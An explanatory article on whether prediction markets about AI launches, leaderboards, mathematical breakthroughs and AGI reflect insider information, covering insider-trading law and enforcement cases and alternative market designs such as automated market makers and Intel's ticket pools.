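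Ties for first place are common because Arena's ranking allows for statistical uncertainty. Under the version Kalshi uses, a model's rank is one plus the number of models that are better by more than the margin of error. The model with the highest score therefore always ranks first, though others may share that rank. Both exchanges break the tie by score, so the outcome depends on scores rather than ranks, and a one-point lead is enough to win the full dollar. Polymarket's alphabetical tiebreaker should have almost no effect on prices.

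The larger difference is that Polymarket's contracts name companies, while Kalshi's name particular models. If Google's Argon overtook Google's Carbon, shares in Google would still win on Polymarket, but a Yes share in Carbon would lose on Kalshi. In October 2026, shares in Google won on Polymarket and every model listed on Kalshi lost. A Google engineer who knew about an unlisted model could have profited on Kalshi only by buying No on the listed ones. The exchanges also check the leaderboard at different times, Kalshi at 10 a.m. Eastern time and Polymarket at noon, so a change between those times could produce different winners.

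### The tests nobody has run

No published study appears to have examined order books or trader accounts in AI markets, and nobody has run Groeger's tests on these markets. Nechepurenko found usable event dates for only five contracts on company disclosures of any kind. The median time from the market opening to the event was about four and a half days, which leaves little time for an early warning.

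A larger study could use *Polymarket-v1 Database*, which covers trades over the platform's whole history. That should be enough to show whether traders changed sides as a launch approached. Repeating Groeger's analysis of unfilled orders would be harder, because offers that nobody accepted don't appear on the blockchain.

Leaderboard markets would be the best place to start, since they repeat every month under similar rules and attract substantial money. A researcher could identify the accounts that bet on Anthropic before it took the lead in February 2026, or on Google before October, and count how many similar bets those accounts had lost in months when the leader stayed the same.

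## Markets on benchmarks, mathematics and AGI

A company chooses a launch date before announcing it, so somebody always knows it early. But a proof of a famous conjecture may not exist until days before the public hears about it, and until someone finds it, there is no private information for a price to reflect. A contract on such a proof may therefore have been sensibly priced at 0.03 six months before it paid out.

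The early price of a contract on an event that later happens can be low for three reasons. Perhaps nobody knew. Perhaps a few people knew but didn't trade, because their employer forbade it or because no contract was worth buying. Or perhaps they did trade and the price hardly moved, because other people were happy to sell them all the shares they wanted. Only the last explanation would support Groeger's view of noise traders. To tell the three apart, a researcher needs to know when the discovery happened and how prices moved between then and the announcement.

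### Forecasts of a Riemann proof

The zeros of the zeta function determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

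The earlier forecasts below come from Manifold and from Metaculus, a site that combines people's predictions without asking them to bet anything.

| Date | Question | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | When will someone settle it? (Metaculus) | Median of December 2059 |
| December 2025 | Will OpenAI find the first proof before 2027? (Manifold) | 5% |
| April 2026 | Same contract | 3% |
| June 2026 | Will an AI settle it before 2035? (Manifold) | 42% |
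| July 2026 | When will someone settle it? (Metaculus) | 2040s |
| Mid-November 2026 | When will someone settle it? (Metaculus) | About 2035 |

The OpenAI contract, Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*, is the least useful of these because a valid proof from anyone else, including Anthropic, settles it as No. An Anthropic employee with advance knowledge could only have bought No shares, which cost 0.97 mana each at the April price and would have returned 3%. One trader, who put the chance of a proof that year below one in 100,000, wrote that it was "just not worth parking mana here for that long". If an employee had bought No shares anyway, the price would have fallen from 3% towards zero, and nobody would have found that unusual.

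The contract on any AI settling the hypothesis before 2035 is a better test. It stood at 41.9% in June 2026 with 85 traders, according to the market tracker Coinrithm. That is about 6% a year if the chance was the same each year. Someone who learned of the proof in November could have more than doubled their mana if the price was still at its June level, but nobody appears to have published the price for the weeks before the announcement.

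### When there was something to know

On 10 August, Anthropic announced a partial result. Mathematicians had previously proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line, and an unreleased version of Claude raised that to 67.2%. A method that covers most of the zeros need not extend to all of them, and Anthropic wrote in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that it did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* also reported that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier.

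In August, the company that announced the proof three months later did not seem to expect one by that route. This is good evidence that nobody knew then that a proof was coming, and even stronger evidence that nobody knew in spring, when prices were low.

Public evidence then built up quickly. An AI solved a Millennium problem in September. On 17 September, The Information reported that OpenAI was close to solving another, in a newsletter by Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem*. On 6 October, OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts on open problems, including one on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the real thing. Even after that, the full proof came as a huge surprise, writes Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*

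The timeline in Alpöge's letter announcing the proof runs from an OpenAI announcement on 6 October to 16 November, when he and Claude had a proof of a more general version of the hypothesis. People could therefore have traded on knowledge of the finished proof for only four days. Before that, Alpöge and any colleagues he talked to may have known that the work was going well, which would have justified a higher probability but not certainty.

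Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, remarked that a week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. That figure is right or nearly right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces the Metaculus forecast from just before the announcement. He adds that many forecasters don't keep their predictions current, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. But Metaculus is not a market, and by Alpöge's timeline the proof was unfinished a week before the announcement, so the forecasters failed to foresee a discovery rather than to detect private information.

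A median in the middle of 2035 also implies about a 1% chance of a proof by the end of 2026, if the chance is the same every week. When one event given a 1% chance happens, it is weak evidence that the forecaster is badly calibrated, although AI produced several such surprises in 2026.

Claude's forecast was much worse. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which Claude gave a proof a 0.05% chance over a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Under the same constant-chance assumption, the Metaculus median implies 0.9% over 40 days. Claude later recognised that its biggest mistake was not considering that someone might be asking because the proof had already appeared. Traders have to make a similar inference when a stranger suddenly offers to buy a contract that has barely traded for months.

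Some people knew during the four days from 16 to 20 November, so a lack of private information cannot explain the market's behavior in that period. They may have stayed out of the market, or bought a few shares without moving the price much. Manifold's betting records could show which happened, but because the site uses play money, an Anthropic mathematician would have had little reason to trade there.

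### A low price that was too high

Kalshi's contract on the next Millennium Prize uses real money, but it pays out when the prize is awarded rather than when someone produces a proof. In April 2026, traders put the chance of an award before 2027 at 6% and before 2028 at 16%, according to Octagon AI, a site that analyses Kalshi markets. By June, those prices had fallen to 3% and 13%, according to Solflare, which also listed 33% before 2029, 38% before 2030 and 58% before 2035.

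The prices for the early deadlines look too high, although someone who saw only the prices might think traders had missed the year's breakthroughs. As Octagon AI notes, a solution must appear in a refereed journal, and about two years must then pass while mathematicians examine it. An award before 2028 would therefore have required publication before 2026, and an award before 2029 would have required it by the end of 2026. As of June, nobody had solved another problem.

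The traders may have expected the Clay Mathematics Institute to make an exception to its rules, or they may not have read them. Reluctance to tie up money explains only part of the overpricing of Yes. A No share on an award before 2028 cost about $0.87 in June, so a trader sure of No could have earned roughly 15% in a year and a half, more than a savings account pays. The overpricing fits the bias towards long shots that Bürgi and colleagues found across Kalshi.

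The Clay Mathematics Institute has shown little sign of hurrying. It published its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) on 4 December, two weeks after the Riemann announcement. Formal verification alone does not meet the prize rules, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). Mathematicians must also understand the proof, and it must gain broad acceptance.

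An insider also had reason to avoid this contract because it is unclear whether even an award for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result would satisfy it. The rules Solflare lists require a positive proof rather than a counterexample, unless a market specifically allows one, and OpenAI's result shows that the equations can break down.

All of this favours the second reason for a low price. An engineer who knew in August or November that a Millennium problem had been solved could have stayed out of Kalshi's market simply because the early deadlines were still likely to resolve No, and a price that didn't change in response to the secret would have been correct.

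### Any AI, any problem

Contracts that name neither a company nor a problem should reflect more information, because news from any lab bears on them. The busiest was Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, which stood at 31% in July 2025 with 173 traders. If that chance was spread evenly over time, traders saw about a 9% chance of a solution by 8 September 2026, so OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, published that day, surprised them, though they had not ruled it out.

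Two smaller contracts show how noisy such numbers can be. Both were about the year in which an AI would solve a Millennium problem, and both offered 2025 to 2029 as one answer. Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* accepted a preprint, a paper that no journal has yet reviewed. Manifold's almost identically titled *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* required peer review or acceptance by the Clay institute, so its probability for 2025 to 2029 should have been lower. But on the same day in July 2025, the stricter contract was at 55% and the lenient one at 31%.

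A trader could have bought Yes on the lenient contract for 0.31 and No on the strict one for 0.45, a total of 0.76, and collected 1 in almost every case. People make millions on Polymarket by removing inconsistencies like this, but nobody had removed this one, which suggests that an insider's knowledge could also have gone unused.

Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* is a deadline ladder on a fixed list of conjectures that includes the Riemann hypothesis. In October 2025, with 16 traders, a solution was priced at 17% before 2026 and 18% before 2027. Taken literally, these prices implied a 17% chance of a solution in the last weeks of 2025 but only a 1% chance in all of 2026. By April 2026, the price for a solution before 2027 had moved in the right direction, to 29%. But with 24 traders, the ladder was still inconsistent. A solution before 2032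 was priced at 68% and one before 2033 at 66%, although any solution that meets the earlier deadline also meets the later one.

Three months later, Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old algebra problem on the list (Fortune, July 2026). The person running the market had to decide whether this counted, because the rules refer to a "valid proof" and require the AI to have done more than 90% of the work. The rise from 18% to 29% probably reflected public progress in AI, and eight new traders and a few thousand mana are too little to suggest a leak.

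Metaculus forecasters moved the wrong way on a similar question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). In January 2025, their median date for an AI working alone to solve a Millennium problem, with publication in a peer-reviewed journal, was December 2033. They gave a 39% chance of this happening before 2030. By November 2025, the median had moved back to June 2035. Only 14 people had forecast by January and 20 by November, so a few newcomers could account for the change.

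### Between discovery and publication

The best time to look for leaks is between finding a result and publishing it. For several results, the exact dates of both are known.

| Result | Found | Made public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Buckmaster's breakthrough on fluid equations | 15 August | By 8 September | Up to 24 days |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution | 5 September | 8 September | 3 days |
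| Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm | 16 October | 26 October | 10 days |
| OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture | 18 October | 26 October | 8 days |
| The Riemann proof | 16 November | 20 November | 4 days |

The Navier–Stokes problem offered the longest opportunity to trade on private information. Willison (2026) writes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had worked on the problem for almost a year before their breakthrough. Rumours of their work prompted OpenAI to make its own attempt, and its agents found a solution in about 88 hours. Buckmaster alleges, according to Scientific American, that OpenAI already had a team on the problem and changed its focus after learning of the pair's work.

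Anyone else who heard the rumours could have bought Yes on a Manifold contract on whether someone would solve Navier–Stokes by 2030. The contract stood at 27% in June 2026 with 67 traders, according to Accrue. A correct bet at that price would have returned almost four times the stake. There is no published price for late August, so it's impossible to tell whether the people who heard the rumours traded. A rise in the first week of September would be hard to interpret anyway, because Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours were already circulating online before the announcement.

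Google DeepMind had been working on the same equations. The description of Manifold's *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?* says that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, predicted in January 2025 that a solution would come within 12 to 18 months. The first full solution came from a rival about two months after that period ended. His public prediction was a much better guide to the date than the market prices were, but someone who bought this contract because of it would have bet on the wrong team.

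In October, people at two labs had unpublished results at the same time. Anthropic's model found a way to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, faster than many computer scientists had thought possible. Kalshi had a contract open on when someone would resolve P versus NP, the Millennium problem that asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The 3-SAT result is closely related to P versus NP but doesn't settle it.

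That contract's price for a resolution before 2028 was still about 5% in mid-November, three weeks after the 3-SAT result became public. If insiders pushed the price up between 16 and 26 October, the effect did not last. Traders either decided that the result made little difference to P versus NP or weren't paying attention. Because the price stayed low after publication, a low price before publication can't show that news of the result hadn't leaked to traders.

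The local smoothing proof, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, is indirectly connected to the Manifold ladder because it implies the Bochner–Riesz conjecture, one of the 129 on the list. But if the person running the market had already accepted the Jacobian counterexample, the relevant contract was near 100% by October and its price had almost no room to rise. Knowing about the proof early would then have earned a trader there little or nothing, however well OpenAI's staff kept the secret.

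### The jump in P versus NP

After the Riemann announcement, the Kalshi price for a resolution of P versus NP before 2028 rose from about 5% to over 50% within roughly a week. Patrick McKenzie, who writes about finance and software, pointed out the jump but had not traded, partly because he did not think he had a better "whisper network" than the marginal buyer.

The buyers may have had private information, or they may have reasoned that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis could soon settle P versus NP. A tenfold rise on news about a different problem suggests that at least one of the two prices was badly wrong. Mowshowitz thinks both were. He calls the rise an overreaction but says the earlier price of 5% was too low. He learned of the market only from McKenzie's post, so the old price may have lasted because few people were looking at it.

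The prices for the other deadlines support the idea of a hurried reaction. By 25 November, the price for a resolution before 2027, then 37 days away, was 16%, which Mowshowitz considered too high. He thought the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low and inconsistent with the price for 2028. If well-informed buyers were responsible, they apparently cared about one or two deadlines and ignored bargains on the others.

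This is the opposite problem from a low early price. P versus NP was still open in early December, so an outsider who sees a jump like this has to judge whether a leak or excitement caused it before the outcome is known. The same difficulty arose with the AI models' forecast for GPT-6 Astra's name, where the unexplained jump turned out to be in the right direction.

### Olympiads and benchmark scores

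The three reasons are easier to separate for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils, than for a conjecture. In 2025, contestants received the problems on 15 and 16 July. OpenAI announced on 19 July that its model had reached a gold-medal score, and Google DeepMind announced the same for its own model on 21 July. Nobody could have known the result before the contest, so a leak could only have happened in the few days between the contest and the announcements. Lab staff could still have formed a well-founded opinion before the contest by testing their models on problems from earlier years.

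In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) gave it 2.3%. The specialists were closer, but one question is thin evidence of greater skill. The forecasts were low because the models that won did not exist in 2022. An accurate market price that year would have required better judgement about AI research, which private information could not have supplied.

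A real-money contract on the 2026 Olympiad was too small for its price to be good evidence of private information. Orrery's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* found only about $2,600 of standing offers on Polymarket, so an enthusiast with no inside knowledge could have moved the price as easily as an insider.

Some contracts concern harder mathematics. Coinrithm listed a Manifold contract on whether an AI would make a breakthrough by the end of 2027 on the hardest problems chosen by Epoch AI, a research group that also runs the FrontierMath test. In June 2026, five months before the Riemann proof, its 50 traders put the probability at 53.4%. They were right to be considerably more optimistic about AI mathematics in general than other traders were about any single famous conjecture, because one success on the list would be enough.

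A contract can also pay according to the score itself. The forecasting column *Mantic Monday* describes one on MNX, an exchange founded by two people from Manifold. Users bet on the year's highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous high.

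The form of the contract affects how much private information is worth. Suppose everybody expects the best score to reach at least 169, and an Anthropic employee knows that the next model will score 174. A Yes/No contract with a threshold of 165 would already trade near $1, so the employee would have almost nothing to gain. A contract that paid $1 a point would offer a profit of up to $5. A Yes/No contract with a threshold of 172 could return more per dollar invested. A low or unmoving price on one threshold therefore doesn't show that staff kept their information to themselves, because what they knew may not have affected whether the score would pass that threshold.

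Unlike conjectures, benchmark scores also have a public history, so a market that only extends the recent trend will look accurate without revealing private information. To find signs of a leak, a researcher would have to take the cases where a new model beat the trend and check whether the price had risen above what the trend implied in the preceding weeks.

### Contracts on AGI

AGI does not even have a date of discovery. The Kalshi and Polymarket contracts depend on announcements or credible reports, and neither requires researchers to agree on what counts as AGI.

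The price of an announcement contract depends on both the probability that OpenAI will have something it could call AGI and the probability that it will then choose to say so. Traders who see a 40% chance of such a system by the deadline, and a 10% chance that OpenAI would then announce it, might pay 0.04 for a Yes share. Traders who see a 5% chance of the system and an 80% chance of an announcement might pay the same, although only the first group expects AGI fairly soon.

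A lawyer who knew that OpenAI was avoiding the word "AGI" would therefore have reason to sell, and could push the price down just as the technology improved. If OpenAI does announce AGI, people will be able to work out from its internal messages when its leaders decided to announce it. It will be much harder to establish when anybody knew that the company had AGI, because researchers may still disagree about whether it does.

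## Rules on insiders and changes in market design

Anyone at Anthropic who bet on the Riemann proof in the four days before its announcement could have given outsiders an early hint, but would probably have broken the company's rules and perhaps the law. Letting insiders trade freely should bring more private information into the prices of AI prediction markets, but it would do some harm to employers and other traders.

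### The argument over insiders

Robin Hanson argues that a market meant to produce accurate prices should welcome insiders, because they know the most. Scott Alexander, who writes the forecasting column *Mantic Monday*, takes the same view. Someone who uses the price of a launch contract to plan next month's work doesn't care whether the buyers were clever analysts or OpenAI staff.

The evidence that insiders improve prices is mixed. The fraternity members who knew that Jeff Bezos would miss the Super Bowl moved the price much closer to the truth. But heavier trading by Polymarket's 1,950 suspected insiders did not measurably reduce the gap between price and outcome. Those traders risked punishment, so insiders may be more numerous and less cautious where their trades are legal.

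Critics worry first that insiders hurt other traders, because market makers who expect insiders charge everyone more. An analyst who has worked out from public hints that a $0.50 share is worth $0.56 can profit if the best offer is $0.53, but not if it is $0.60. At $0.60 she has no reason to buy, so the price never reflects her research. The insider might eventually correct the price, but perhaps only on the last day.

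Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty described this problem for company shares in a 1992 model, in which insider trading can make prices less informative by discouraging outsiders from doing research. Stock-market data support the model. Robert Bushman, Joseph Piotroski and Abbie Smith studied 100 countries and found in 2005 that more analysts followed companies after a country first enforced its insider-trading laws. A launch date gives analysts much less to study than a company's finances do, so the effect may be smaller in AI markets.

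Insiders haven't driven market makers away from Kalshi's single-name markets, and Bartlett and O'Hara found that market makers profit more from these markets than from others. But Kalshi prohibits insider trading, so its record can't show what would happen if every employee of an AI company could bet openly.

The other objections apply even if insiders make prices more accurate. Employers trust staff with launch dates, and a public price that reveals a date also reveals it to rivals. Bets also give staff a reason to change what happens. Suppose a safety tester had bought $1,000 of Yes shares in GPT-6.1 Astra's October release at $0.29. The tester would have made a profit of almost $2,450 if the model launched, which is a bad incentive for somebody deciding whether it had passed.

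Supporters can reply that an employer can punish its own staff, as OpenAI did, without help from an exchange or a government. That may protect a company's secrets, but only if it can find out who is betting. Some supporters may also think the public deserves to know when a model fails its safety tests. A falling price is a poor way to tell them, since it could equally be falling because the company is short of servers, whereas an employee who talks to a regulator can explain what went wrong.

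### The charges against a Google engineer

On 27 May 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer who lives in Switzerland. According to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, he looked up confidential data in an internal tool and bet on it through the Polymarket account AlphaRaccoon, which Haeju Jeong had publicly accused. Prosecutors allege that he risked about $2.75 million between 15 October and 4 December 2025 and made about $1.2 million.

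The data came from Year in Search, Google's annual list of popular searches. Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* reports that one bet was on the singer d4vd becoming the year's most-searched person. Gesmer Updegrove's *CFTC Targets Alleged Insider Trading on Polymarket* describes near-perfect accuracy across at least 23 contracts. When prosecutors announced the charges, they did not mention the account's bets on Gemini 3.0, so the case doesn't establish that anyone traded on secrets about an AI model.

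The case is still useful evidence on timing. The alleged trades spanned seven weeks, whereas some suspected insiders bet on the attack on Iran only hours ahead. If he held every share to the end and all of them paid out, the reported totals imply that he paid an average of 2.75/(2.75 + 1.2), or about $0.70, per share. He may therefore have put much of the money into outcomes that other traders already considered likely, or his own purchases may have pushed prices up.

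Google told Axios that all its employees had access to the tool. If many of them had been trading on the list, competition should have quickly moved the prices close to $1 or $0 and left little profit for anyone. The size of the alleged profit suggests that few of his colleagues were betting, although the list may also have changed during those weeks.

Spagnuolo faces up to 10 years in prison for commodities fraud and up to 20 each for wire fraud and money laundering. In a parallel civil case, the CFTC (2026) wants him to give up his profits, pay restitution and penalties, and accept a trading ban. These are still allegations. His lawyers asked the court to dismiss the criminal charges on 2 September, and nobody appears to have reported a ruling by early December.

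Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), which quotes Wired, sets out the defence. His lawyers do not flatly deny that he used internal information. They argue instead that:

- The bets were gambling, not swaps. A swap is a type of derivative that the CFTC regulates, and the lawyers say the government's definition would cover even a charity raffle.
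- US law does not apply to an Italian living in Zurich who bet on a platform that is closed to Americans and run through a company based in Panama.
- The search data had no commercial value to Google.

The gambling argument matters most for AI markets. If courts accept it, the CFTC could lose its power to police insider trading in contracts like these, including those on language models as well as pop singers. Accepting the jurisdiction argument would have a narrower effect, but it could still matter because many AI researchers live outside the United States and could bet on Polymarket's international site. The argument about commercial value applies mainly to wire fraud, which requires a scheme to take money or property.

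Another court may consider the gambling question first. Gannon Van Dyke, the soldier accused of betting on the capture of Nicolás Maduro, has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is provisionally set for 7 December (Charalambous, 2026, *Tentative trial date set for soldier who allegedly made $400,000*). The judge has left for trial the question of whether such contracts are swaps (Tupikova, 2026, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*).

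### What regulators, exchanges and employers prohibit

US commodities law allows some trading on private information. For example, a farmer may sell wheat futures because his own harvest looks good. The law prohibits trading on information obtained by deception, or in breach of a duty to the information's owner. An analyst who infers a launch date from public code can therefore trade on it, but an engineer who reads it in a confidential memo can't. Someone who trades after hearing the date from a friend at the company may also be breaking the law.

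The CFTC regards event contracts as swaps under its exclusive jurisdiction, as PYMNTS reports. On 23 November 2026, it adopted permanent reporting rules for the exchanges it regulates. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File*, lists what they require:

| What exchanges must provide | When | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Time, size and price of each trade, published online | As soon as practicable | 60 days after official publication |
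| Each contract's outcome and the data source used to settle it | By noon the next business day | 60 days after official publication |
| Each trader's name, contact details, occupation and employer, and anyone with a financial interest of at least 10% in the account | Daily, by 9 a.m. | 12 months after official publication |

The version proposed earlier in the year would have made exchanges keep the identity records for at least five years after a contract ends, according to Seward & Kissel's *CFTC Publishes Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Prediction Markets*. These records should make it easy to find OpenAI staff who bet on an OpenAI launch under their own names, but they won't reveal a flatmate who bets for them. Because the rules cover exchanges registered in the United States, they apply to Kalshi and Polymarket's American exchange, but not directly to Polymarket's international site,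 where most of the suspicious AI bets took place.

Kalshi has announced plans to make some users disclose their employer, PYMNTS reports. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元* (2026), adds that the requirement applies to particularly sensitive markets and that Kalshi is also setting up a channel for whistleblowers. Some of Kalshi's contracts are stricter than the law. For example, its Millennium Prize market bans trading on private information regardless of how the trader got it.

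Polymarket's rules also prohibit trading on stolen confidential information and illegal tips. The company told Axios that it had worked closely with prosecutors on the Spagnuolo case and that blockchain trades leave a trail. The trail shows which account traded, but investigators still have to find out who owns it.

OpenAI has dismissed an employee over such bets, and Google called Spagnuolo's alleged conduct a serious breach of its policies and placed him on leave. Other employers' rules may have gaps, since a policy written for shares may not cover a bet on a model's name. After the charges, the law firm Debevoise advised companies in *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) to check whether their confidentiality and personal-trading policies cover prediction markets.

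### Who can still inform the price

These rules bar the people who know the most about AI milestones from trading. Prices can still reflect public evidence, outsiders' analysis of it, and any illegal trading the rules fail to stop.

Illegal trades are likely to be a weak and late signal. Suppose an engineer could make $10,000 by betting on a launch date, but thinks there is a 5% chance that her employer will find out and fire her. If losing the job would cost her $400,000, the expected cost is $20,000, twice the profit. Someone with a less valuable job or more confidence that they won't be caught might still bet. But they would have good reason to use a new account, bet little and wait until the last few days, all of which make the trade less useful to an outsider.

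Enforcement can therefore make prices less informative in the weeks before a launch, even if it makes the market fairer. It might also attract analysts who no longer fear losing to insiders. Nobody has measured which effect is larger in AI markets. The new trade reports should help researchers study this on Kalshi. They will be able to compare prices with the first public report of each event, both for the period before exchanges start collecting employers' names and for the period after.

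Market designers can pay outsiders more for good analysis or give staff a lawful way to contribute, but they can't make it legal to trade on a confidential memo.

### A market maker with a fixed budget

An automated market maker lets people trade even when few others are willing to. Hanson's version, the logarithmic market scoring rule, also limits how much its sponsor can lose.

Suppose a foundation wants to know when a lab will release its next model. It offers shares in four outcomes: October, November, December, and any later date or no release. If traders have bought *q*₁ shares of the first outcome, *q*₂ of the second and so on, the market maker calculates

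*C* = *b* ln(exp(*q*₁/*b*) + exp(*q*₂/*b*) + … + exp(*q*ₙ/*b*)),

where *n* is the number of outcomes and *b* is an amount that the sponsor chooses. Each trader pays the increase in *C* that their purchase causes. The price of a tiny additional purchase of outcome *i* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*) / (exp(*q*₁/*b*) + … + exp(*q*ₙ/*b*)).

The prices always add up to $1. Before anyone trades, each of the four outcomes costs $0.25.

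Let *b* be $1,000. An analyst thinks December is likely and buys 1,946 December shares. Since exp(1.946) is 7, the sum inside the logarithm rises from 4 to 10, so she pays 1,000 × (ln 10 − ln 4) = $916. The December price is now 7/10, or $0.70. If the release comes in December, she collects $1,946, for a profit of $1,030; otherwise she loses the $916.

A trader who moves the winning outcome's price from *p* to *r* always gains *b* ln(*r*/*p*), which is a loss if *r* is lower than *p*. If the next trader moves it from *r* to *s*, their gains add up to

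*b* ln(*r*/*p*) + *b* ln(*s*/*r*) = *b* ln(*s*/*p*).

The sponsor's total loss therefore depends only on the first and last prices, however many people trade in between. The first price is 1/*n* and the last can't exceed 1, so the sponsor can lose at most *b* ln *n*. In this example, that is 1,000 × ln 4 = $1,386.

The choice of *b* involves a trade-off. Suppose someone who knows that the release will be in December has only $300 to spend:

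| *b* | Sponsor's maximum loss | December price after the $300 purchase | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $139 | 0.96 | $135 |
| $1,000 | $1,386 | 0.44 | $575 |
| $10,000 | $13,863 | 0.27 | $850 |

With a larger *b*, informed traders earn more, but a small trade is less noticeable. Fans also find it harder to distort the price. If they do, another trader can profit by correcting it immediately. For example, if the true chance of December were 0.25 and a fan had pushed the price to 0.70, an analyst who moved it back to 0.25 would make $430 on average when *b* is $1,000.

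This design fixes thin trading but does less about timing. Suppose the December price is $0.30 when the company announces the release. Whoever reads the announcement first can buy until the price is almost $1 and make nearly $1,204. Everyone who traded earlier shares the other $182. Most of the foundation's money goes to a fast reader who has told it nothing new. Closing the market before the news would prevent this, but nobody outside the company knows when to close it. Shrinking the payoffs on later trades, as Chen and colleagues suggest, would help with this problem and would also discourage traders from waiting for others to reveal their clues.

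Money also stays tied up until the contract settles, unless the sponsor pays interest on it. The legal bar remains, so the subsidy would mainly pay outside analysts. Subsidising 100 Yes/No contracts on AI milestones with a *b* of $10,000 each would cost at most about $693,000. That could be good value for leaderboards and benchmarks, where analysts can learn a lot from public evidence, but it is unlikely to uncover a closely guarded launch date.

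### Intel's ticket pools

The chipmaker Intel tested a design without buyers and sellers in a long-running trial of sales forecasting. Benjamin Gillen, Charles Plott and Matthew Shum adapted the design from pari-mutuel betting at racetracks, where all the stakes go into a pool that the winners share. They reported the trial in *A Pari-Mutuel-Like Mechanism for Information Aggregation* (2017).

The organiser divides the possible results, such as quarterly sales figures, into ranges. Each participant receives a budget that they can spend only on tickets for the ranges they choose. Everyone can see how many tickets are on each range. Once the real figure is known, people who hold tickets on the correct range share a prize. The organiser treats the proportion of tickets on each range as its probability.

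For example, suppose the ranges are launch months, the prize is $1,000, and participants have placed 125 of 500 tickets on December. Each December ticket would pay $1,000/125 = $8 if the launch came that month. Someone who thinks December has a 40% chance would value such a ticket at $3.20, while the average ticket is worth $2. People who share that belief should keep moving tickets to December until it has 200 of the 500. Each December ticket would then pay $5 and be worth $2, and December's share of the tickets would match the 40% belief.

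Participants here also have a reason to wait, because latecomers can copy everyone else. To discourage this, the mechanism raises the ticket price as the session goes on, so people who wait get fewer tickets for their budget.

Gillen and colleagues found that the sales forecasts were very accurate, especially over short horizons and for products that Intel sold directly. They were often more accurate than Intel's official forecast, which is impressive because Intel has good reason to forecast its sales carefully. The higher accuracy for short horizons and direct sales would also make sense if the mechanism was collecting private information, because staff presumably know more about their direct customers' next orders than about sales through other firms a year ahead. However, anyone who had seen the official forecast could start from it and adjust, so the trial doesn't show that the mechanism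 could replace the official forecast.

The design doesn't need a market maker or a supply of losing traders, and participants don't tie up their own money. Nobody can dominate through wealth, but that is a disadvantage when one person knows the answer. Suppose 20 participants have equal budgets, one knows that the launch is in December, and the other 19 spread their tickets evenly over four outcomes. If she puts all her tickets on December, its share of the total is only 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.25, or about 29%. The others would have to notice the small rise from 25% and guess the reason.

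The mechanism therefore looks better suited to information spread across many people, such as progress on a large engineering project, than to a secret that one person knows in full. A public version would need to check identities, since someone with 20 accounts would get 20 budgets. An engineer who used confidential information in a public pool would still breach her duty to her employer. Intel avoided this confidentiality problem by running the trial among its own staff.

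### Markets inside AI companies

An AI company could do the same. It could ask employees when a model will launch, what it will score or whether it will pass its safety tests, and give them free tickets or play money with a modest prize. Staff would not betray the company's trust by betting, because the company would have agreed to this use of its information. It could publish the prices after a fixed delay.

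Cowgill and Zitzewitz's study of Google's old internal markets suggests that forecasts from internal markets can be useful, even though Google's staff were at first too optimistic about deadlines. Google opened a second internal market, Gleangen, in 2020. No AI company appears to have committed to publishing prices from an internal market on its unreleased models.

A longer delay gives outsiders less warning. If staff put the chance of a launch at 0.80 four weeks beforehand and the company publishes that figure three weeks later, the public gets one week's warning. A week's delay would have been too long to give any warning in the four-day gap before the Riemann announcement. Companies would probably want the longest delays for their most valuable secrets. They could let a regulator or an outside safety evaluator see some prices immediately, which would help with safety tests without telling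 rivals about a launch.

An internal market could also encourage the trading it is meant to replace. Its price would summarize what the safety testers and the launch team separately know, and any employee who can see it could bet on that information through an anonymous Polymarket account. The company could show prices only to a small group, but participants would then find it harder to learn from each other.

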